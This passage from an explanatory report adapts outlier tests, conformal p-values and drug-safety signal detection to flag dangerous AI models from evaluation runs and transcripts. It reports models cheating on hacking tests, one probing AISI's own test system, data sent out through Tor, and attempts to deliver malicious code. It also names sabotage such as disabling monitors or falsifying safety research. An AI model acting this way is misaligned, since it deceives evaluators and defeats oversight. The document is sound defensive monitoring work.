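Some model always has the highest rate in its group. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, call a hospital *extreme* if it is in the tail of the group's distribution and an *outlier* if it is beyond what that distribution allows. If ordinary models' rates follow Beta(1, 199), as in the 3-in-50 example, the highest true rate among twenty of them averages about 1.8%. A model with that rate would be extreme but not an outlier. Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, similarly ask whether a provider is worse than the true worst member of an ordinary group would be.

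If the fitted distribution is meant to describe only ordinary models, the evaluator should look for outliers. If it is meant to cover dangerous models too, as a mixture prior is, there should be no outliers, so the evaluator should look for models whose rates are probably above some threshold.

Jones and Spiegelhalter object to using the group average as that threshold, as several medical studies had done. Under Beta(1, 199), 37% of models have rates above the 0.5% average, and with enough runs an evaluator could be nearly certain that almost all of those models are above average. The 96% probability that the model with three hits is above average is therefore less alarming than it looks. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend using an external target or a high percentile of the group instead. For a release decision, the natural target is the 2% limit. The relevant figure is then again the 26.5%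 posterior probability that the model exceeds that limit, which depends on the prior.

### Two tests of three hits in 50 runs

The simplest null hypothesis is that every ordinary model has the same rate, 0.5%. At that rate, the probability of three or more hits in 50 runs is 0.0021. With twenty models, the usual cutoff of 0.05 would produce about one false alarm per round if p-values could take any value. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The p-value for the model with three hits is just below this cutoff, so this *common-rate test* flags the model.

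The other null hypothesis allows ordinary models to differ. If the model's rate is a random draw from Beta(1, 199), the probability of three or more hits is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (249 × 248 × 247) = 0.0077.

This *spread test* does not flag the model. In a round of twenty ordinary models, the chance that at least one gets three or more hits is 14%, compared with 4% if all their rates are exactly 0.5%.

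For scores with bell-shaped errors, Jones and Spiegelhalter's formulas show where the two tests part. Each measures how many standard deviations a score is from the mean:

common-rate score = (own score − group mean) / √(sampling variance)

spread score = (own score − group mean) / √(sampling variance + between-model variance)

As runs accumulate, the sampling variance shrinks toward zero and the common-rate score grows without limit. A model with a rate of 0.8% would average 80 hits in 10,000 runs, compared with 50 at a rate of 0.5%. The common-rate test would almost certainly flag this model, even though its rate is far below the release limit. The spread test would not flag it, because 0.8% is unremarkable under Beta(1, 199).

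The spread test has the opposite weakness, since it treats existing differences between models as normal. Jones and Spiegelhalter defend this for hospitals because no statistical adjustment fully accounts for how sick each hospital's patients are. For infections with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* at 163 English hospital trusts, they estimated that real differences between trusts made up 87% of the variance. The common-rate test flagged many of these trusts, while the spread test accepted the vast majority. AI evaluators have less reason to excuse such differences, because they can give every model the same tasks.

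### Leaving the tested model out

In AISI's October test, Mythos 5's rate of 60% was only 2.1 standard deviations above the average of the eight models, which was about 14%. A spread test with a correction for eight models would not flag it. Much of the spread, however, came from Mythos 5 itself. The other seven models averaged 7% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and by that standard Mythos 5 was 4.6 standard deviations out. (These figures are rough, since such uneven rates do not follow a bell curve.)

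Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, measured this effect on deaths after children's heart surgery. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, 41 of 143 operations on infants ended in death, or 29%, compared with 11% at eleven other English hospitals combined. When they estimated the spread between hospitals from the other eleven alone, Bristol's p-value was 0.002. When they included Bristol, the estimated spread doubled and the p-value rose to 0.024, which would not be significant after correcting for twelve hospitals. A third version predicted new deaths from Bristol's own posterior, so the prediction depended largely on Bristol's own record, and the resulting p-value of 0.23 gave no sign of a problem.

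The choice matters as much in the 3-in-50 example, if the other two hits came from two different models:

| Comparison | Probability of three or more hits | Below 0.0025? |
|---|---|---|
| Common rate of 0.5% | 0.0021 | Yes |
| Beta(1, 199), from earlier rounds | 0.0077 | No |
| Spread fitted to this round, tested model included | about 0.02 | No |
| Rate of the other nineteen models, 0.21% | 0.0002 | Yes |
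| Exact test | 0.0011 | Yes |

The fourth row exaggerates the evidence because it treats a rate estimated from two hits as exactly known. The exact test avoids estimating a rate by taking the round's five hits as given. It calculates the chance that at least three of them would fall in this model's 50 runs if all 1,000 runs were equally likely to be hits. For AISI's July test, where nine of the ten hits were in Mythos 5's 43 runs, the same calculation gives 0.0003. That is well below the cutoff of 0.007, corrected for seven models, although the July runs were not fully independent.

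Leaving a unit out cannot make up for too little data. When Marshall and Spiegelhalter cut all the hospitals' numbers to about a tenth, Bristol's death rate stayed nearly the same, at four deaths in 14 operations, but its p-value rose to 0.056.

### Funnel plots and false discoveries

A *funnel plot* shows such tests for a whole group at once. Each unit is a point, with its observed rate on the vertical axis and its amount of data on the horizontal axis. A flat line marks the expected rate. Control limits, usually two and three standard errors from that line, narrow as the amount of data increases. Points outside the limits are candidates for investigation. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) plots changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 English trusts. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, while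 about eight would be expected there by chance alone.

Limits based on standard errors are unreliable for rare hits. At an average rate of 0.5%, the limit three standard errors above the mean for 50 runs is about 3.5%, so a model with two hits (4%) falls outside the funnel. An ordinary model has a 2.6% chance of two or more hits, although a three-standard-error limit should flag only about 0.1% of ordinary models. Under exact binomial probabilities, a model needs four hits to cross the 0.1% limit.

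Evaluators who test many units also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm low. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged units that are ordinary. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use it to criticize HealthGrades, a US rating company that labeled hospitals as unusually good or bad for falling outside a 90% range. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals beyond each end of the range, and HealthGrades reported 10% to 15% at each end, so between a third and a half of its labels were probably false.

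To control the false discovery rate, statisticians commonly use the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*. With twenty models and a 5% rate, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20. The first *k* models are flagged. A single model with three hits still has to get below 0.0025, so the spread test's 0.0077 is too high. But if four models had three hits each, the fourth p-value would have to be below only 0.01, and the evaluator would flag all four. (This keeps the spread at Beta(1, 199). Refitting it to the round would widen it and could hide them again.)

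The 5% threshold is a convention from scientific publishing. If the next step is only to read three transcripts, an evaluator can accept a false discovery rate of 20%, which also flags the single model with a p-value of 0.0077.

England's healthcare regulator could check how well its risk screening worked because it inspected both the tenth of trusts ranked most at risk and a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors checked some of the trusts' claims to meet official standards and overturned 26% of them in the high-risk group and 13% in the random sample. Screening doubled the chance of finding a problem, but the random inspections showed how much it missed. AI evaluators could check their own flags by reading some randomly chosen transcripts alongside the flagged ones.

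### Fitting the null to the middle of the group

Leaving out one model at a time does not help when there are several outliers, because each still widens the spread used to judge the others. Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, use an *empirical null* to avoid this problem. They first convert every provider's record into a common-rate score. If the providers differed only by chance, these scores would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers then fit a bell curve, the empirical null, to the scores in the middle of the group, where outliers are unlikely, and judge every provider against it.

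They applied the method to deaths at 6,363 US dialysis facilities. The fitted standard deviation was 1.23 for small facilities, 1.40 for medium-sized ones and 1.61 for large ones. A large facility therefore needed a score of about 2.5 to be flagged, instead of the usual 1.64. Xia and colleagues' final version lets the curve change smoothly with size. With a cutoff meant to flag 5% of ordinary facilities, the two methods flagged these shares:

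| Facility size | Common-rate test | Empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Medium | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Large | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Nobody knows which of these facilities were truly bad, so the lower figures are not necessarily better. In simulations where Xia and colleagues made 5% of providers outliers, the empirical null flagged a test provider about as often as a method given the true spread. A test using an ordinary estimate of the spread flagged it less often because the outliers had inflated that estimate.

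Like the spread test, the empirical null excuses all ordinary variation. Xia and colleagues let the user choose what share λ of the real differences to excuse, from 0 (the common-rate test) to 1 (the full empirical null). The data cannot determine λ, so the user has to rely on expert judgment. A low λ seems right for models tested on identical tasks. The larger obstacle for AI evaluators is the number of units the method needs. Xia and colleagues recommend 50 to 300 providers in each size group.

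### How often shrinkage misses bad providers

Medical statisticians have long compared fixed-effects models, which estimate each provider only from its own patients, with random-effects models, which shrink each estimate toward the average. The table uses Xia and colleagues' formulas to calculate how often each would flag a provider. The settings come from one of their simulations, in which chance error for a single patient is four times as large as the typical real difference between providers. Every test has a nominal 5% cutoff. The random-effects column shows results for the rule that Jones and Spiegelhalter criticize, which flags a provider if it is probably above average.

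| Patients | True distance above average | Fixed effects (common-rate test) | Random effects (above-average rule) | Spread test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 standard deviation | 20% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 standard deviations | 77% | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 standard deviation | 80% | 77% | 3% |
| 100 | 3 standard deviations | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Shrinkage halves the chance of catching a very bad provider when that provider has only ten patients. With 100 patients, shrinkage no longer affects that chance, and the tests differ only in whether they also flag moderately bad providers.

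Other comparisons had similar results. In the simulations of *Outlier classification performance of risk adjustment methods when profiling multiple providers*, fixed effects consistently detected the largest share of true outliers but also raised many false alarms, while random effects was among the most conservative methods. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* also found random effects conservative in real hospital data. The four methods it compared gave the same classification to 90% to 98% of hospitals, but that agreement is inflated by the many hospitals that are ordinary by any method. After correction for chance agreement, five of the six pairs of methods agreed only moderately at best.

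*High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients* (Nguyen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) concludes that shrinkage reduces statistical power too much to be worthwhile for dialysis facilities, partly because bad outcomes are common there. About 31% of hospital stays are followed by another within 30 days, so the raw rates are already fairly stable. This reasoning does not carry over to a behavior with a rate of 0.5%. An evaluator who drops shrinkage for rare behavior gains power but must be ready to check many more false alarms.

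### From models to transcripts

All these tests only count hits, so they miss any behavior that nobody has defined as a hit. According to AISI, the first sign of the July incident came when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A run's *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned, contains many signs like this that hit counts leave out. Transcripts also give the evaluator far more units to compare, since twenty models with 50 runs each produce 1,000 of them.

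AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting hacking tasks. It warns that models with similar success rates may differ in how often they do something disruptive or misreport their progress. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it often shows the model's intentions before the model acts. But that reasoning is not always available. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in a study of cheating on AISI's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, so a detector that reads only the reasoning would have nothing to examine in those cases.

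### Conformal p-values

To test a transcript, an evaluator needs a score for how strange it is. The score can come from any program, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, but the raw number does not reveal how often an ordinary transcript would score as high. *Conformal inference* turns the score into a p-value. The version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study has four steps:

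1. Collect transcripts known to be ordinary and split them into two sets.
2. Use one set to develop the strangeness score.
3. Score the *n* transcripts in the other set, which serves as the reference.
4. Score the new transcript and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of reference transcripts that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

If two of 999 reference transcripts score higher than the new one, its p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. An ordinary new transcript is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, however the scores are calculated or distributed.

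This guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, but an evaluator has only one. With 999 reference transcripts and a cutoff of 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and the same rate applies to every transcript tested against that set. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of reference sets, but these have less power to detect outliers.

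The shared reference set also makes the p-values depend on one another. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many tested transcripts as reference ones, Fisher's test raises a false alarm in 20.5% of batches.

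Detecting rare behavior requires a large reference set. Suppose one of 1,000 transcripts is a true outlier and the evaluator accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. To be flagged, that transcript needs a p-value of at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value with 999 reference transcripts is 0.001, so the evaluator would need at least 9,999 reference transcripts.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Whether the method catches anything depends on the score, as *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) notes in applying conformal methods to AI agents. A score based on transcript length will give valid p-values but miss any sabotage in a transcript of normal length.

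### Detectors built for agent transcripts

Researchers have recently developed strangeness scores for AI agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks whether the steps of a run satisfy conditions that normal runs satisfy. On its own benchmark, it beat five general-purpose language models given the same task. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector on successful runs and altered copies of them, and the detector can stop an agent before its next step. The paper also found that general-purpose models struggle to recognize the bad runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) takes 32 milliseconds, compared with more than 500 for a language model acting as judge. It scores 0.88 to 0.94 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies found, while the judges scored up to 0.95.

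These results come largely from artificial anomalies, and anomalies are usually much more common in benchmarks than in real use. Suppose half of a benchmark's transcripts are anomalous, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the normal ones. Its F1 score is 0.9. If only one transcript in 200 is anomalous, about 4% of the transcripts the same detector flags will be anomalous. An evaluator can still use such a detector to choose which transcripts to read first.

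### Many weak signals

A model may also behave unusually across many transcripts without any single transcript being unusual enough to flag. Suppose 25 of 1,000 transcripts have p-values of about 0.01, when chance would produce ten that low. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% flags none of them, since the 25th p-value would have to be at most 0.0025. Yet an excess of 15 is hard to explain by chance.

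*Higher criticism*, an idea of John Tukey's that the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004, tests for such an excess. For a cutoff *t* and *m* transcripts, it calculates

(share of p-values at or below *t* − *t*) × √*m* / √(*t*(1 − *t*)),

and takes the largest value over a range of small cutoffs. In the example, the value at *t* = 0.01 is 0.015 × 31.6/0.0995, or 4.8 standard errors. Because the method picks the most striking of many cutoffs, the evaluator has to simulate ordinary data to learn how large the maximum gets by chance.

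The formula also assumes independent p-values, which conformal p-values are not. With 999 reference transcripts, the uncertainty in the reference set adds as much variance as the tested transcripts do, so the excess falls from 4.8 standard errors to about 3.4. A significant result does not identify which transcripts account for the excess of 15, but it justifies reading all 25 or running more tests on the model that produced most of them.

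### Strange but safe, dangerous but common

A transcript can be strange for harmless reasons. In AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, one model refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which would make its transcripts stand out from those of models that always comply. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used automated transcript analysis and found a serious bug in the software around one set of agents. A transcript can also show both a faulty test and dangerous behavior. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test system.

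Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user asked for. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behavior is anomalous only in relation to the task or its safety requirements. For example, deleting a folder can be routine in one run and sabotage in another, and a score computed without the instructions will not distinguish the two.

A danger that every model shares is harder to detect because comparing the models with each other can't reveal it. All five models in AISI's cheating study tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and The Decoder gives rates of 12.6%, 11.4%, 9.1% and 7.8% for the others. If each model had 475 runs, the average rate is 11.0% and the standard error for each model is 1.4 points. All five are then within a funnel plot's three-standard-error limits, so none is an outlier, though even the lowest rate is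 nearly four times the 2% limit in the 3-in-50 example. Conformal p-values can also miss cheating if the reference transcripts contain cheating that nobody noticed. An evaluator therefore has to compare each model with a fixed limit as well as with the other models, and have people check the reference transcripts for the dangerous behavior.

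## How drug-safety monitoring finds rare harms

Drug regulators look for rare dangers on a much larger scale than AI evaluators do. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will usually not appear in a clinical trial of a few thousand people. Once the drug is on sale, doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects, and regulators search the reports for drugs and medical events that appear together more often than expected. Most combinations have very few reports, so regulators shrink their estimates heavily. But they usually flag a combination when the lower end of an interval around the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, which makes it harder for shrinkage to hide a danger.

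The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one of the largest databases of these reports. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives its size as 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential *signals*, meaning enough evidence that a medicine may be causing an event to justify an investigation. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, including 33 that EMA staff had validated. Most potential signals therefore go no further than the initial staff review.

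### Observed and expected reports

To check one combination, an analyst sorts all the reports in the database into a two-by-two table:

| | Event of interest | All other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

If the drug has nothing to do with the event, the event should make up the same share of the drug's reports as of all reports. The expected number of reports is then

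*E* = (*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*),

and the *observed-to-expected ratio* is *a*/*E*. Measures that compare counts in this way are called *disproportionality measures*.

In the 3-in-50 example, models take the place of drugs and runs take the place of reports. The suspicious model has 3 hits and 47 clean runs, and the other nineteen together have 2 hits and 948 clean runs. At the overall rate of 5 hits in 1,000 runs, the expected count for 50 runs is 0.25 hits, so the ratio of observed to expected hits is 3/0.25, or 12.

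Two common measures leave the suspicious unit out of the comparison. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports. For the model, that is 6% divided by 0.21%, or 28.5. The *reporting odds ratio* is *ad*/(*bc*), which is (3 × 948)/(47 × 2), or about 30. Neither involves any shrinkage. The 95% interval for the reporting odds ratio is

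exp[ln(*ad*/*bc*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)],

which runs from 4.9 to 185. The usual alarm rule, as *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives it, requires a lower end above 1 and at least three reports, or sometimes five. The model meets the three-report version. If it had only two of the round's five hits, the lower end would still be 2.1, and only the minimum count would prevent an alarm.

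### Why regulators shrink small counts

Unshrunk ratios are especially unreliable when the expected count is tiny. Suppose a database has a million combinations, each with an expected count of 0.01 and no real association. About 10,000 of them will have at least one report by chance, which gives each of those a ratio of 100 or more. *Data Mining at FDA*, a white paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows ratios of 10,000 that come from a single report. The agency's shrinkage method reduces them to nearly 1.

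A simple way to shrink is to add half a report to both counts:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5).

Norén and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind for any observed-to-expected ratio, to protect against chance findings when expected counts are low. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts works as a weak prior centered on a ratio of 1. With one report, the shrunken ratio cannot exceed 1.5/0.5, or 3, however small the expected count. With hundreds of expected reports, the added halves make almost no difference. For the model with three hits, the ratio falls from 12 to 3.5/0.75, or about 4.7.

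### An alarm on the lower bound

The *information component* is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio. It is zero when the observed count equals the expected one, and each additional unit means a doubling. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, used it to search 11.8 million FDA reports for serious events linked to a class of diabetes drugs. They approximated the lower end of its 95% interval as

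lower bound = information component − 3.3/(observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2/(observed + 0.5)^1.5,

and counted a combination as a signal if this was above zero.

For three hits, the information component is log₂ 4.7, or 2.22. Subtracting 1.76 and 0.31 leaves a lower bound of 0.15, so the model just qualifies as a signal. With two hits and the same expected count, the lower bound is −0.86, so the model does not qualify.

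This result is consistent with the posterior mean of 1.6% that let the same model pass. The lower bound of 0.15 corresponds to a ratio of 1.1, which is good evidence that the model is worse than average. But the release limit of 2% is four times the average, and three hits are too few to establish a ratio that high. Jones and Spiegelhalter's objection to using the average as a threshold applies here too, but it matters less because a signal only starts an investigation.

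### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

The FDA's routine searches use a more elaborate method that the statistician William DuMouchel introduced in 1999, the *gamma-Poisson shrinker*. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *pvEBayes*, set out the model behind it. The number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, with a mean of λ × *E*. Here λ is the true ratio for that combination of drug and event. The analyst then proceeds in three steps:

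1. Describe the spread of λ across all combinations with a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves over positive numbers. One is meant for ordinary combinations and the other for real signals.
2. Choose the two curves and their relative shares so that they best fit all the counts in the database.
3. Combine this prior with each combination's own count to get a posterior for its λ.

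Analysts usually report two numbers from the posterior. The *EBGM* (empirical Bayes geometric mean) is the central estimate, and the *EB05* is the value that λ has a 95% probability of exceeding. *Disproportionality analysis of drug-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy using spontaneous reports* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common alarm rule that requires an EB05 of at least 2.

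This is the same kind of prior as the earlier mixture of 95% ordinary and 5% dangerous models, whose average rates of 0.5% and 10% are 1 and 20 times the group average. The table uses two gamma distributions with means of 1 and 20 and a shape parameter of 1. The expected count is 0.25 throughout. Lower bounds are in parentheses. For the half-report method, the lower bound is the information component's bound converted back to a ratio.

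| Hits in 50 runs | Raw ratio | Half-report method | EBGM (EB05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 (0.6) | 2.5 (0.7) |
| 3 | 12 | 4.7 (1.1) | 5.3 (1.3) |
| 4 | 16 | 6.0 (1.8) | 10.8 (2.5) |

Three hits raise an alarm under the information component's rule but not under the EB05 rule, even though the gamma-Poisson shrinker gives the higher lower bound. This is because the EB05 rule requires a ratio of at least 2, while the information component's rule only requires a ratio above 1. Wang and colleagues counted a drug as a signal only if four measures all flagged it, which left 72 of 298 drugs. They acknowledge that this may miss some real harms. Such a rule would not flag the model with three hits.

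The shrinkage method has nevertheless found real problems. According to the FDA, the first vaccine safety signal detected by this method alone was for fever-related seizures in young children after the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. The analysts had set the threshold and baseline before looking at the data, so they could not adjust the rule to fit the result.

### Tests against known side effects

Researchers can test these measures on old reports about drugs whose harms are now known. One test used ten confirmed drug-harm pairs from the FDA's database and compared the date of the first alarm with the date the drug left the market.

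| Measure | Harms detected, of 10 | Average lead over withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio (unshrunk) | 10 | 30 months |
| Proportional reporting ratio (unshrunk) | 9 | 27 months |
| Information component (shrunken) | 9 | 30 months |
| Gamma-Poisson shrinker (shrunken) | 7 | 14 months |

Shrinkage alone does not explain these differences, because the information component did about as well as the unshrunk measures. The gamma-Poisson shrinker's poor result may be due mostly to a stricter cutoff. The study covered only ten harms and did not count false alarms, and reducing false alarms is the main reason to shrink.

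A much broader comparison tested 15 alarm rules, based on five measures, on 220 products in seven databases. A rule's performance depended strongly on its cutoffs, but the choice of measure made no appreciable difference to the performance it could achieve. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* reviews this work and notes that when rules caught more real harms, a larger share of their alarms was often false. That share grew over a drug's time on the market.

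A shrinkage method can outperform other methods if its alarm rule suits the task. In a comparison of five automated methods, the best was a version of the gamma-Poisson shrinker whose alarm rule uses the posterior probability that a combination is *not* a signal. At a false discovery rate of 5%, it found 87% of the known signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the responsible committee began to investigate.

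Unshrunk measures can also be useful when they require a sensible minimum number of reports. EMA tested the proportional reporting ratio on its own database, with an alarm whenever there were at least three reports and the lower end of the 95% interval was above 1. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that this rule could have detected about 54% of the important side effects in the study earlier than routine monitoring did. In later work on the same database, raising the cutoff for the lower bound reduced false alarms but missed many more real side effects.

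None of these measures separates real side effects from false ones very well. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested how often the two shrunken measures rank a real side effect above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a set of 1,148 combinations, the information component scored 0.67 and the EBGM 0.66; on a set of 158, they scored 0.62 and 0.60. Regulators therefore need people to read the cases behind an alarm, and evaluators who borrow these measures will need them too.

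### When one strong signal hides another

The expected count comes from the same database as the observed count, so one very strong association can raise the expected count for everything else. Drug-safety analysts call this *masking*.

Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for drugs linked to progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain disease. Of 7,244 pairings of the disease with a drug, 1,848 involved natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Natalizumab's proportional reporting ratio was 38, and its EBGM was 28. Shrinkage has almost no effect with so many reports. The gap arises because the EBGM's expected number includes natalizumab's own reports, which make up a quarter of the total. Those reports also raise the expected number for every other drug by about a third.

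The effect would be much larger in AISI's October test. Models tried to deliver malicious code in about 450 of the 3,100 runs, and Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra made almost nine-tenths of those attempts. Opus 4.8 tried in about 16 of its 200 runs. At the average rate for all eight models, the expected count would be about 29, so Opus 4.8's ratio of observed to expected attempts is 0.55. That makes it look safer than average, even though its 8% rate is four times the limit in the 3-in-50 example. Leaving the two worst models out of the average lowers the expected count to about 5 and raises the ratio to 3.2. The information component's lower bound is then 0.75, which is a clear signal.

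Bright, Kontsioti and colleagues (2025), in *MCSG*, automate this removal. Their algorithm estimates the ordinary rates, sets aside any count that would be very unlikely under them, and repeats both steps until the estimates are stable. It did better than the usual methods on artificial data with strong masking and on a reference set covering 69 drugs and 792 events. It works best when most drug-event combinations are ordinary. Processing a large database can take hours, so Bright and colleagues suggest using the algorithm for occasional full reviews, such as once a quarter.

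Leaving a drug-event pair's own reports out of its expected count also reduces masking. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) uses *bc*/*d* as the expected count, which makes the observed-to-expected ratio equal to the reporting odds ratio. In the 3-in-50 example, this lowers the expected count from 0.25 to 0.10 and raises the information component's lower bound from 0.15 to 0.48.

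The choice of comparison group also matters. Zhou and colleagues first compared each diabetes drug with all other drugs and found a strong signal linking canagliflozin to Fournier's gangrene, a rare, life-threatening infection. The signal disappeared when they compared canagliflozin only with other diabetes drugs. Diabetes itself increases the risk of this infection, so the narrower comparison removes one source of false alarms. But it can remove a real signal if the other drugs carry the same risk, and the FDA had warned about this infection for canagliflozin's whole class.

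### More flexible priors and finer categories

A mixture of two gamma distributions may be too simple for real data. Tan and colleagues plotted the observed-to-expected ratios for 46 side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found a peak at zero, another near 1 and several smaller ones at higher values. Their method uses as many gamma distributions as the data support. They also adapted two existing methods that spread the prior over a grid of possible ratios.

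In simulations, these flexible priors detected signals about as well as existing methods, or better. Their larger advantage was in estimating how strong each signal was. This matters to regulators because ratios of 1.5 and 4 may both count as signals but have very different medical consequences. The improvement is smaller for an alarm used only to choose which cases to read. Twenty models also provide far too little data to fit such a prior.

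An evaluator could get more data by counting many kinds of behavior for each model, but would then have to decide how finely to divide them. *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues* (DuMouchel, 2012) describes the same choice in clinical trials. Separate analyses of closely related side effects may each have too few cases. Merging the side effects into one category gives larger counts but can hide one that the drug causes among others that it doesn't. DuMouchel compromises by analyzing the side effects separately and partially pooling the results, to the extent that their patterns agree. He advises pooling only side effects that might share a medical cause. By the same reasoning, an evaluator might pool several ways of inserting malicious code, but not malicious code and flattery.

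### Events that call for review after a single case

Some harms are too serious for safety monitors to wait for a statistical signal. Under the half-report method, two reports can never produce a signal, because even with an expected count of zero, the information component's lower bound would be −0.27. The method would not flag a drug that caused two deaths from a disease that almost nobody gets otherwise.

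EMA keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA's *Signal management* describes the list as a safety net. EMA and national regulators use it to pick out reports that deserve special attention regardless of the statistical criteria, so even a single case can lead to a manual review. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, for which one case would be weak evidence against a drug.

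Such a list has to stay short. EMA also keeps a broader list of important medical events, which Zhou and colleagues used to select reports for analysis. It covered 39% of the 57,818 records for the diabetes drugs they studied, far too many to investigate individually in depth.

For sabotage, an evaluator could designate behaviors that are very harmful and hard to explain innocently. These would include sending malicious code to an outsider, disabling the system that monitors the model, and secretly falsifying the results of safety research. Deleting a folder would not qualify, because it is often routine. A person would read the transcript after a single instance of a designated behavior, even if the model's estimated rate were well below the limit. AISI's security team responded similarly to the July incident, stopping the evaluation over a single run.

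How much review such a rule requires depends on the grader. An evaluator can read the ten or so false flags that the grader in the earlier example produces per 1,000 runs. At a million runs a day, the same grader would produce about 10,000 false flags daily, and the evaluator would need a more accurate grader or a shorter list. The list cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so evaluators still need statistical searches and checks for strange transcripts.

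### Reports have no denominator

Disproportionality measures exist largely because regulators do not know how many people took a drug without harm. The *b* in the two-by-two table counts reports of other problems with the drug, and the table leaves out patients who had no problems. Suppose a drug has 50 reports, three of them for liver failure. If a news story about headaches prompts 450 more reports, liver failure falls from 6% of the drug's reports to 0.6%, although the drug is just as dangerous. Warnings can also change what people report. Zhou and colleagues saw peaks in reports about the diabetes drugs they studied in 2015 and 2018, and suggest that FDA warnings may have caused them.

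A high ratio therefore does not measure how large the risk is. Wang and colleagues' ratio of 38 for natalizumab does not mean that patients who take the drug have 38 times the usual risk of the brain disease. They note that even in high-risk groups, such as multiple sclerosis patients on natalizumab, only a few in a thousand get the disease.

An evaluator knows how many runs were clean, so they can estimate the rate of dangerous behavior directly. They can also base the expected count on the release limit instead of the group average, which prevents masking. At a 2% limit, the expected count in 50 runs is 1. With three hits, the information component's lower bound is −0.85, and it takes five hits, or 10% of runs, to raise an alarm. Waiting for the lower bound to exceed the limit therefore requires strong evidence that the model is dangerous. That is a high bar for a product not yet on the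 market, and an evaluator who can order more runs has less reason than a drug regulator to accept it.

After release, the AI company still knows roughly how often people use its model, but it may not know how many of those uses gave the model an opportunity for sabotage. Outside researchers who have only public incident reports know neither number, so they are in much the same position as a drug regulator.

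## Detecting a sudden jump between model versions

An evaluator can also compare a model with its own earlier versions. A common way to reduce noise in a series of scores is to average each new score with the old ones. This shrinks the new score toward the past scores and can hide a sudden gain in a dangerous skill.

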